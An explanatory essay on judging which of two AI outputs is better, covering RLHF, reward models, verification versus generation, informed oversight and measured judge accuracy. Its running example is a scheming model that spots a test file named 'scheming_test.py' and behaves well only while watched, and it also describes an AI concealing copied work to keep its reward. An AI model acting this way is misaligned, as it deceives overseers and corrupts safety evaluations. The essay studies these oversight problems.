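# Judging which of two solutions to a complex task is better, and what the difficulty means for overseeing AI

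## Why AI training relies on choosing the better of two answers

Developers train AI systems partly by comparing solutions. A judge, either a person or another AI model, looks at two solutions to the same task and picks the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce solutions like the one the judge picked. "Solution" here means any output, from a one-line answer to a program, a proof or a research plan. This method works as long as the judge can tell which solution is better, but on complex tasks judges often can't, and the system is then trained on their mistakes.

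Suppose the task is to design an experiment on whether an AI model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Plan A runs the model through 500 test situations ten times each and includes detailed statistics, but its test code is in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model can see it. Plan B has 60 situations and rougher statistics, but its file name doesn't reveal what is being tested. A scheming model that notices Plan A's file name can behave well until the test is over, so 5,000 good results would be weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. Someone from outside the field would probably still choose Plan A, because it looks more thorough. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give this file name as an example of a mistake that an AI research agent might make and a human researcher probably would not. They worry more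 broadly that AI-written safety research could look convincing and be wrong.

### Why trainers ask for comparisons instead of scores

Developers commonly train AI on rankings of solutions, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). A judge could instead score each solution separately, and the book describes a five-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent" as one simple way to do this.

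Scoring two solutions separately is an unreliable way to compare them when they are close in quality. For example, someone could try to work out whether a cup of coffee today will improve Alice's life by estimating how happy she will be in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtracting. Both estimates would have large errors and the true difference is tiny, so the result would be nearly all error. Similarly, if two solutions have true qualities of 71 and 70, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the scores averages 1 point with a standard deviation of about 14. The scores then put the pair in the right order about 53% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

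A judge who compares the two solutions side by side can focus on where they differ, and much of what made the scores uncertain cancels out because it is common to both. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge gets the order right about 69% of the time. The hope is that this error depends on the size of the difference between the solutions and not on everything else about them, but it isn't guaranteed to be small. In the pair of plans above, the difference that matters is a file name, which a judge may never look at.

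One can write a judge's verdicts as a function C(a, a′), which is positive when a is better than a′, negative when it is worse, and further from zero the bigger the gap. The function should be antisymmetric:

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

Swapping the two solutions changes only the sign of the comparison function C(a, a′). With such a function, training doesn't need scores for individual solutions. Instead, two agents play a game in which one proposes a and receives C(a, a′), while the other proposes a′ and receives C(a′, a), so their rewards add up to zero. At equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its proposals, so neither proposes anything unambiguously worse than another option it could have thought of. This holds even if the judge's preferences are circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can represent those preferences, because A would have to score higher than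 itself, but the game still has an equilibrium in which the agents vary their proposals at random, as players do in rock, paper, scissors.

The judge may want to see what each action leads to, but often the agent can carry out only one of them, so the judge has to guess about the other. "Worse" also means worse in the judge's opinion, so if the judge is mistaken, the equilibrium will reflect the mistake.

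How much people gain from comparing is an empirical matter, and Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured it. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people in each. Chance decided whether a person gave numbers (how far apart are these two cities?) or picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings, so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. Five of the tasks had known answers:

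| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing gave better results in every row and took roughly half the time or less, but on the spelling task people were still wrong 40% of the time when comparing. A comparison also carries less information than a score, since it has only two possible outcomes, while a mark from 0 to 100 has about a hundred. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough, and suggest checking this by trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. This is good advice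 for city distances but harder to follow for experiment plans, where known answers are scarce.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train AI on comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari video games. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores for the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better for the Atari games. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned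 to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Training a language model this way starts with one that can already follow instructions. Developers have it write two or more solutions to the same prompt, and a judge says which is better. Some interfaces also let the judge record how much better, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often keep only the choice. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. This does little harm with one-second clips, but on a hard task it would delete the record of which solutions the judges could not compare. The choice also shows only which solution is better and, as Lambert notes, both may be wrong.

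The next step is to fit a reward model, which is a model that gives every solution a score, r. The scores have to account for the judge's choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If solution A scores 2 and solution B scores 1, the formula predicts that the judge will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would not change them, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

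Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between scores, and stresses that the result is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality. The score reflects whatever the judge was responding to. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human slips by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the right choice is. This assumption doesn't correct for consistent errors. If a judge reliably prefers Plan A to Plan B, the scores that fit the data best will rank Plan A higher, even if Plan B is better.

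The formula also assumes that preferences form a single ranking. A judge who prefers the first solution to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first violates this assumption. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as the reason for newer methods that train on a game between solutions, much like the game with C(a, a′).

The last step is to train the policy, the model that produces the solutions. It writes solutions to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from a reference version of the policy. This process is practical because the reward model can score far more solutions than people could read. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate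 reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the pairs.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to Lambert, RLHF is used mainly where quality is hard to specify, as with style and tone. AI models now make many of the comparisons, but the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The exact mix they use is not public.

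### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks are harder to judge than others. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, even though few could write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, and their judgments are good training data.

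The trouble arises with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether the next AI model will scheme. A vote among five readers of Plan A helps if each overlooks something different. But if the flaw is systematic, so that all five admire the 500 situations and none thinks about the file name, asking fifty more readers of the same sort will probably produce the same answer with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century scientists widely accepted, without evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

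In practice the categories overlap. Code that tests a model for bad behaviour either runs or fails to run, which is crisp, but someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results, and those decisions are fuzzy.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who co-wrote the 2017 work on human preferences, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the company's researchers had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although their oversight research had focused on these for much of 2025. Leike was not sure why, but his best guess was that extra reasoning does not help much on the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels. Those tasks would then be a poor test of methods that work by adding reasoning.

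### Two reasons why a comparison can be hard

The forum post *benchmarking real work* (2026) points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to check whether someone has reached a clear goal. Similarly, when a judge compares two solutions, sometimes there is no fact about which is better, and sometimes one is better but the judge cannot tell which.

The experiments of Shah and colleagues include both questions of taste and questions of fact. In one of the two tasks without known answers, people rated advertising taglines, and the researchers could measure only how often people disagreed, which was 29% of the time for those who compared. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, but some is surely taste, and more checking would not remove that part. The distance between two cities, however, is a fact even if nobody taking part knows it. If people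 disagree about the distance, at least one of them is wrong, but their agreement proves little because they may all be making the same mistake.

Many real comparisons mix the two. Which experiment plan is better depends on what the experiment is for, but once the purpose is fixed, as it was for Plans A and B, whether the file name spoils the test is a question of fact. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described this hidden-fact version as a choice between two labels. He said the true answer is "out there somewhere", but the people doing the training usually don't get to see it. He added that developers could mostly pay people to supply the answers for the time being, but that this would eventually stop working.

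Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. Such methods are already needed in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision does not scale easily when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Some proposals split a hard question into easier ones, and others have AI systems argue in front of the judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reviews several of these proposals and concludes that it is too early to rank them for agents in real use. All of them are designed to reveal facts the judge has missed, but they cannot settle a difference in taste.

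Leike identifies a common assumption behind these methods, that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. Lambert gives nearly the same idea as a core reason why comparison data works. The assumption is plausible for Plan A once someone has pointed to the file name, since seeing the problem then takes a few seconds. It is much less clear whether a judge would have found the problem without that help.

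## Deciding whether a task is easier to check than to do

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku may take half an hour, but checking a completed grid mostly means confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The gap is wider for factoring a number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Someone who factors 8,633 by trying the primes in order needs 24 divisions to reach 89, the first one that works. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If the two primes have 1,000 digits each, as in an example from *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a computer can still check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, a fact that internet security relies on.

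Leike argues that the same is true of most things people care about. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which Leike wrote at OpenAI in 2022, lists "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism about having AI do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If the principle holds, researchers can let AI produce the research and spend their time evaluating it. Leike's examples include sport, where spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which are much easier to compare than to build.

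In these examples, though, people have a lot of help judging quality. A football match has a scoreboard, and someone who buys a phone can use it for a week. Buyers of nutritional supplements, another of Leike's examples, have no such help. They can't tell what is in a capsule without expensive lab equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. An experiment plan seems more like the capsule than the phone, because a reader can't tell from the results whether the test fooled anyone.

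### P, NP and programs that halt

Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and P. A question is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid can serve as the evidence. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size, such as its square or cube, so the question has to cover grids of any size, not just nine by nine. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, but whether it does is still an open problem, known as P versus NP.

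The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people read too much into this. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the lesson, according to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, is only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since a program can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program doesn't always settle the question, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

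Several commenters objected that the example compares two different jobs. With a Sudoku, the solver and the checker face the same puzzle. In the halting example, the writer can choose any program that halts, while the checker has to handle every possible program. If the checker only had to handle simple programs, that job would be easy too, since a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly argues that although no procedure can predict what every program will do, people routinely predict some of what a particular program will do, and programmers can write code so that it is easier to check.

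One commenter proposed a better example, which is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97, but someone who receives only the result, 8,633, has to factor it to be sure, which is infeasible for very large numbers. If the person who made the number also provides 89 and 97, the check is easy. The difficulty of checking a solution can therefore depend on what comes with it.

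### Sending back what the judge cannot check

Another reply used a pile of sand to argue that a judge doesn't have to decide borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile more than six inches tall, since one can make it twelve inches. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, suppose a judge wants a program that halts, and someone submits one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The judge can ask for a different program without working out whether this one halts.

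This seems right, and it means that Turing's result is no obstacle to a judge who may reject anything unclear. But such a judge will also reject some good solutions. If an AI system finds that an odd-looking change to an experiment makes it more reliable, and nobody can work out why, a judge who accepts only what they understand will reject the change.

Sending things back also works only if the judge notices that something is unclear. Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when an adversary is looking for cases that will fool the judge. A fooled judge feels sure, so doesn't ask for another try. The adversary needn't be a person or even have a plan. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation pressure in AI-written research to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

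Wentworth added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter with the pile of sand answered that nobody would dare write papers under that rule either, and that handing work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching a cheat.

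Whether that is enough depends on the stakes and on how many chances the judge gets to catch a bad solution. Suppose a judge catches each bad solution 30% of the time. If an AI system submits ten bad solutions and the judge's misses are independent, the judge has about a 97% chance of catching at least one. If the misses come from a systematic error, the judge can miss all ten for the same reason, so the ten chances are effectively one. If there is only one bad solution, and developers will release a powerful model because of it, the judge has a 70% chance of missing it.

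The commenter also suggested using the principle twice. Someone hiding a security hole in a program can put all their effort into one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody has found the hole, confirming it is usually easy. In the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike made the same argument for having a second AI system look for bugs. The system names an input and a line of code, and a person checks whether the program goes wrong there. This makes false alarms manageable, but a third commenter asked what happens when the reports stop. The person can confirm and fix every reported bug and still have no good reason to think that none remain.

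It is also unclear how often a flaw stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed to it. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred, and that in software someone can settle the matter by carrying out the attack. In results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, the commenter found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is mildly encouraging, but it is one person's impression of one contest. Two researchers who disagree about how much an experiment reveals about scheming also have no equivalent test to settle the matter.

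### When checking is easier but still too hard

A task that is easier to check than to do can still be hard to check, which people often overlook. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 200 hours to check properly, checking is five times easier, but a judge who has two hours still can't check it properly. For training, the judge needs enough time, knowledge and money to complete the check.

Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is mainly about the second claim. Wentworth guesses that most objects in an ordinary house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, are bad in ways that the buyer didn't notice and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects alignment research outsourced to AI to go wrong in the same way. Wentworth attributes the view that checking is generally easy to Paul Christiano,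 the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. A commenter read Christiano as making the weaker claim that many tasks can be delegated in a way that makes the work easier to evaluate than to do. A house full of mediocre goods is compatible with that claim, because the owner of a disappointing fridge still did far better by choosing one in a shop than by trying to build one.

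In the comments, Wentworth says that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gives choosing a fridge as an example, since nobody could write down a formal test for which fridge is best for them in the long run. Another commenter pointed out that this has little to do with NP. P and NP apply to questions with an exact mathematical statement, and "which fridge is best for me?" has none. The example does show that a judge can be unable to decide because the question is unclear, and no amount of computing would help with that.

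For some problems, it is clear what a solution must do, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it does it. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector caused the failure, because finding out would be a large project.

Leike's best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, and the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But even if two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share NeurIPS accepts, they would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Some of the remaining agreement could also come from both committees favoring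 papers that look thorough, whether or not they are good.

Leike grants in *Why I'm optimistic* that such examples don't imply that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but thinks they point strongly that way. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike limited the principle to "a lot of tasks that we care about", and counted alignment research among them. Leike also accepts that the principle could fail for code that nobody can safely run. If a program might contain something malicious, a reviewer has to find the problem by reading, and rewriting the program from scratch could be easier.

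### Comparing two solutions

Comparing two solutions for training is often easier for the judge than checking whether one is correct. Suppose a delivery van has to visit 20 addresses and return to the depot, and two proposed routes are 84 km and 91 km long. The judge can tell which is shorter by adding up 21 distances for each. To show that 84 km is the shortest possible, the judge would have to rule out every other route, and there are about 1.2 quintillion of them. Some methods can do this without trying every route, even for many more than 20 addresses, but no known method is quick on every large map.

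The judge doesn't need that proof to train a route planner. Repeatedly comparing two routes, keeping the shorter one and asking for another will steadily improve the routes, even if nobody knows how close they are to the best. But the distances have to be right. If the map lists a 20 km road as 2 km, the planner will soon send every van down that road.

Comparing programs can be much harder. Suppose two programs put lists of names in alphabetical order, and one of them has a rare bug. If the judge tries a list on which their outputs differ, the judge can easily see which output is in the wrong order. But if the outputs match on a thousand lists, the bug could still appear on the next one. No general procedure can decide, for any two programs, which is right on all inputs, for much the same reason that none can decide which programs halt. A commenter on Wentworth's first post noted that it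 is easy to check a proof that a program does what it should, so the difficulty of checking again depends on what the solver provides.

Comparing can also be harder than checking. If two essays each contain a false statement, a fact-checker can reject both, but a judge who has to pick the better essay must decide which false statement matters more, and there may be no agreed answer.

### What the finished solution leaves out

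Sometimes the judge can't find the flaw no matter how long they study the solution. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to paint original pictures, and it produces two equally beautiful ones, one new and the other a close copy of a painting the judge has never seen. Comparing them doesn't help, because they differ in how the system made them. Training will then reward copying if it is easier than inventing.

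Alignment researchers call this the informed oversight problem. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes a judge, B, and a weaker system, A, which produces a solution y and receives the reward B(y). The solution's true value is U(y). The reward gives A a reason to do its honest best only if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as anyone could make with all of A's information. B's estimate may be worse than that even if B is smarter, because A may reach conclusions while producing y that B never reaches.

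Two similar-looking examples from Arbital have different remedies. In one, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in only part of the grid. B can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution, because the solutions B finds are mostly different. The remedy is to ask A for the rest of the grid. In the other example, B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. Someone who knows about a hidden message can reveal it, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. Originality raises the same problem, because an earlier painting can prove that a picture is a copy, but nothing A could hand over would prove that no such painting exists.

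This has already happened with research. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave AI-written research documents to 13 experts. Experts in earlier studies had been asked how novel and feasible such ideas were, but Gupta and Pruthi asked theirs to look for existing work that the documents resembled. The experts found that 24% of 50 documents were plagiarised, and the researchers checked these cases with the people who wrote the original papers. A further 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi also found that automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching copied ideas. The documents didn't acknowledge their sources, so someone who read only the document had little reason to suspect plagiarism. The true figures may be higher, since an expert who finds no source may have missed one.

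One remedy is to show the judge how the system worked. A log of the papers it opened would expose some copying, but not copying from a paper it memorised during training. Developers could also reward the system for explaining its choices by adding a bonus for informative explanations to the judge's rating. But Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. A system that copied a painting would lose most of its reward by saying so, so it does better by not mentioning the copying unless the bonus is large enough to make up for the loss.

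### Questions to ask about a task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, and many can be checked at once. The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality, which Wei calls low noise. Finally, it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem. This last condition matters most for comparisons. Completed Sudoku grids don't meet it, unlike delivery routes, because a grid is either right or wrong.

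Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A fast and accurate check helps because it lets a model train for many steps and learn a lot from each. Wei also cites as evidence that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. As Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular.

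Wei's conditions don't ask directly whether a flaw is visible in the solution, but the copied painting shows that it is worth asking. Here is how some tasks do on these questions:

| Task | Is there an agreed truth? | How long does a check take? | How far can one trust the result? | Do flaws show in the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a completed Sudoku | Yes | A minute or two | Almost completely | Yes |
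| Finding the shorter of two routes | Yes | Seconds, by computer | As far as the map is right | Yes, given a good map |
| Deciding whether a new diet is healthy | Yes, once "healthy" has a definition | Years | Moderately | No |
| Deciding whether a research idea is original | Partly, since overlap comes in degrees | Hours of searching | More when the search finds a source than when it doesn't | No |
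| Choosing between experiment Plans A and B | Yes, once the purpose is fixed | Minutes or days, depending on the reader | Not far, if readers share a blind spot | Yes, to someone who knows where to look |

One should ask these questions about a particular property rather than the task as a whole. Wei says that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though it took a team of engineers years to build. A layperson can check whether the photos load, but security is harder to check. Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

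Preparation can also make a solution easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests makes it quick to check a program that would be tedious to read. For Plans A and B, someone could first list the clues that might let a model detect that it is being tested, including file names. An outsider with that list would probably choose Plan B. But an expert would have to write the list, and the outsider would still miss any clue the expert hadn't thought of.

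## Measuring how often judges pick the better solution

To test whether that list of clues helps, someone could give outsiders a few hundred pairs of experiment plans, let half of the outsiders use the list, and compare how often each group picks the better plan. The share of correct picks is the judges' accuracy. Measuring it requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each pair from a source more reliable than the judges.

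### Where the correct verdicts come from

The most direct way to find out which solution is better is to try both and compare the results. For research ideas this is slow and expensive, so Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took outcomes from published papers. They collected pairs of ideas that were compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. They didn't compare ideas across papers, because a difference in results might then come from how each team set up its experiments.

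Even recorded outcomes need checking. Wen and colleagues used an AI model to extract the results, and it sometimes misjudged which result was better. For example, a high rate of successful attacks is good in a paper about attacking models but bad in one about defending them. People found that 11% of the examples were mislabelled in the first round of cross-checks and 2.5% in the fourth. If 11% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect judge will seem only 89% accurate.

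An easier method is to make pairs with a known answer and hide the answer from the judges. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, neuroscientists saw two versions of a published study's abstract, one of them with an altered result. GPT-4 made some of the altered versions, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases", according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. The 171 neuroscientists picked the original 63.4% of the time over 1,011 trials, while AI models averaged 81.4%. The neuroscientists were clearly better than chance but far from reliable. The answer key assumes that the published result is right, but if that result was a fluke, the altered abstract might be the true one.

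When there is no outcome to look up, experts who know more than the judges can sometimes mark the answers instead. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than the judges but worse than the experts. The judges try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. This imitates a future in which AI knows more than anyone overseeing it, except that someone can still check the answers.

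Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind. Its numbers are now history, since today's models would do far better on the same questions, but the design is still useful. One set of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams in specialised subjects. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of some 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes for each question. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts. For each set, four people answered 100 questions alone and 100 others while chatting with the model:

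| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but people sometimes believed the model's confident false claims. On MMLU, answers that the group gave with 99% confidence, the maximum, were right only 81% of the time. The participants also had an easier task than real overseers would, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn when to trust the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group, with unaided scores of 84% and 89%, because the design requires judges who know less than the model.

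Sandwiching works only if the experts are right. If the experts who grade the comparison of Plans A and B also overlook the file name, outsiders who choose Plan A will be marked correct.

### Why agreement cannot stand in for accuracy

Because ground truth is scarce, researchers often report agreement, or how often judges give the same verdict. Wen and colleagues measured both agreement and accuracy. They gave 45 pairs of ideas about language models to 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. A researcher's verdict matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, similar to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But the majority picked the winning idea only 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The agreement figure is also raised by counting each person's own vote towards the majority. If five people voted by flipping coins, on average 69%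 of them would be in the majority.

Agreement is also easy to reach when most items get the same verdict, as with rejections at NeurIPS. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct, and agreed on 84.7% of the comments written by people. However, two scientists who each called a random 90% of the comments correct without reading any would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.81 on the same data, and neither statistic measures whether the scientists were right.

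In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge assessed the same attempts by AI agents twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but the researchers still needed human labels to find out which verdicts were wrong. The paper also cites a separate study of the same benchmark in which AI judges were poor at spotting failures. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the judges would rank the successful one higher at most 65% of the time.

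Human experts are less consistent. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the others moved by one point. These figures may rest on as few as eight scores, since all the percentages for this test are multiples of one eighth. People may not know they are inconsistent, since they often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the other one, an effect called choice blindness.

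The rate at which judges agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If two judges disagree about a fact on 40% of pairs, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy is at most 80%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because judges who always agree could always be wrong.

### What 45 pairs can show

The experts' 48.9% is 22 pairs out of 45. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n pairs is

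1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 45 pairs and a share near one half, the margin of error is almost 15 percentage points, so the true accuracy of the experts' majority vote could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Such a vote is very unlikely to be right 75% of the time, but the result doesn't show that the experts were only guessing.

Wen and colleagues also built an AI system by combining a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs with a tool for finding relevant papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. If the system's successes were unrelated to the experts', there would be about 23 pairs that only one of them got right, split roughly 15 to 8 in the system's favor. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time, so the 45 pairs are only weak evidence that the system is better than the experts. The evidence that it can predict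 results at all is much stronger. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, with a margin of error of about two points, though the experts didn't judge the full set.

The best expert in each topic scored 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose these experts by their results on the same pairs. If five people each judged nine pairs by flipping a coin, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The experts' errors overlapped more than coin flips would, which lowers the 69% somewhat, but a score of 60.0% is still no evidence that even the best experts had any skill.

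The experts did seem to share one mistake. When the worse of two ideas was more mathematically complex, its complexity often misled them.

### Predicting which ventures will raise more money

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models and people to predict which of two technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 projects were still raising money, so nobody could know the answers yet. The AI models compared all 435 pairs in both orders, 346 managers each made some of the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. The best investor got 67% right, the managers' combined ranking 56%, and another investor 52%.

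The 435 pairs come from only 30 projects, so they provide much less evidence than 435 independent pairs would. One surprise success can overturn 29 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole projects. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). That model was also the best of 19, some of which did much worse.

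Both people and models worked from summaries of about 500 words written by GPT-5, and these may have left out details an investor would notice on the project's page. The study also measures how well judges predict which project will raise more money, and that project may not have the better product. A lab comparing experiment plans would want to know how well judges pick the better plan.

### How ratings changed once researchers did the work

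Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested experts' opinions of research ideas by having people carry the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had preferred the AI's. Si and colleagues assigned 43 of these ideas at random to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the work. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects. These are the average ratings out of ten:

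| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On every scale, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end. With only 43 ideas, the final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be.

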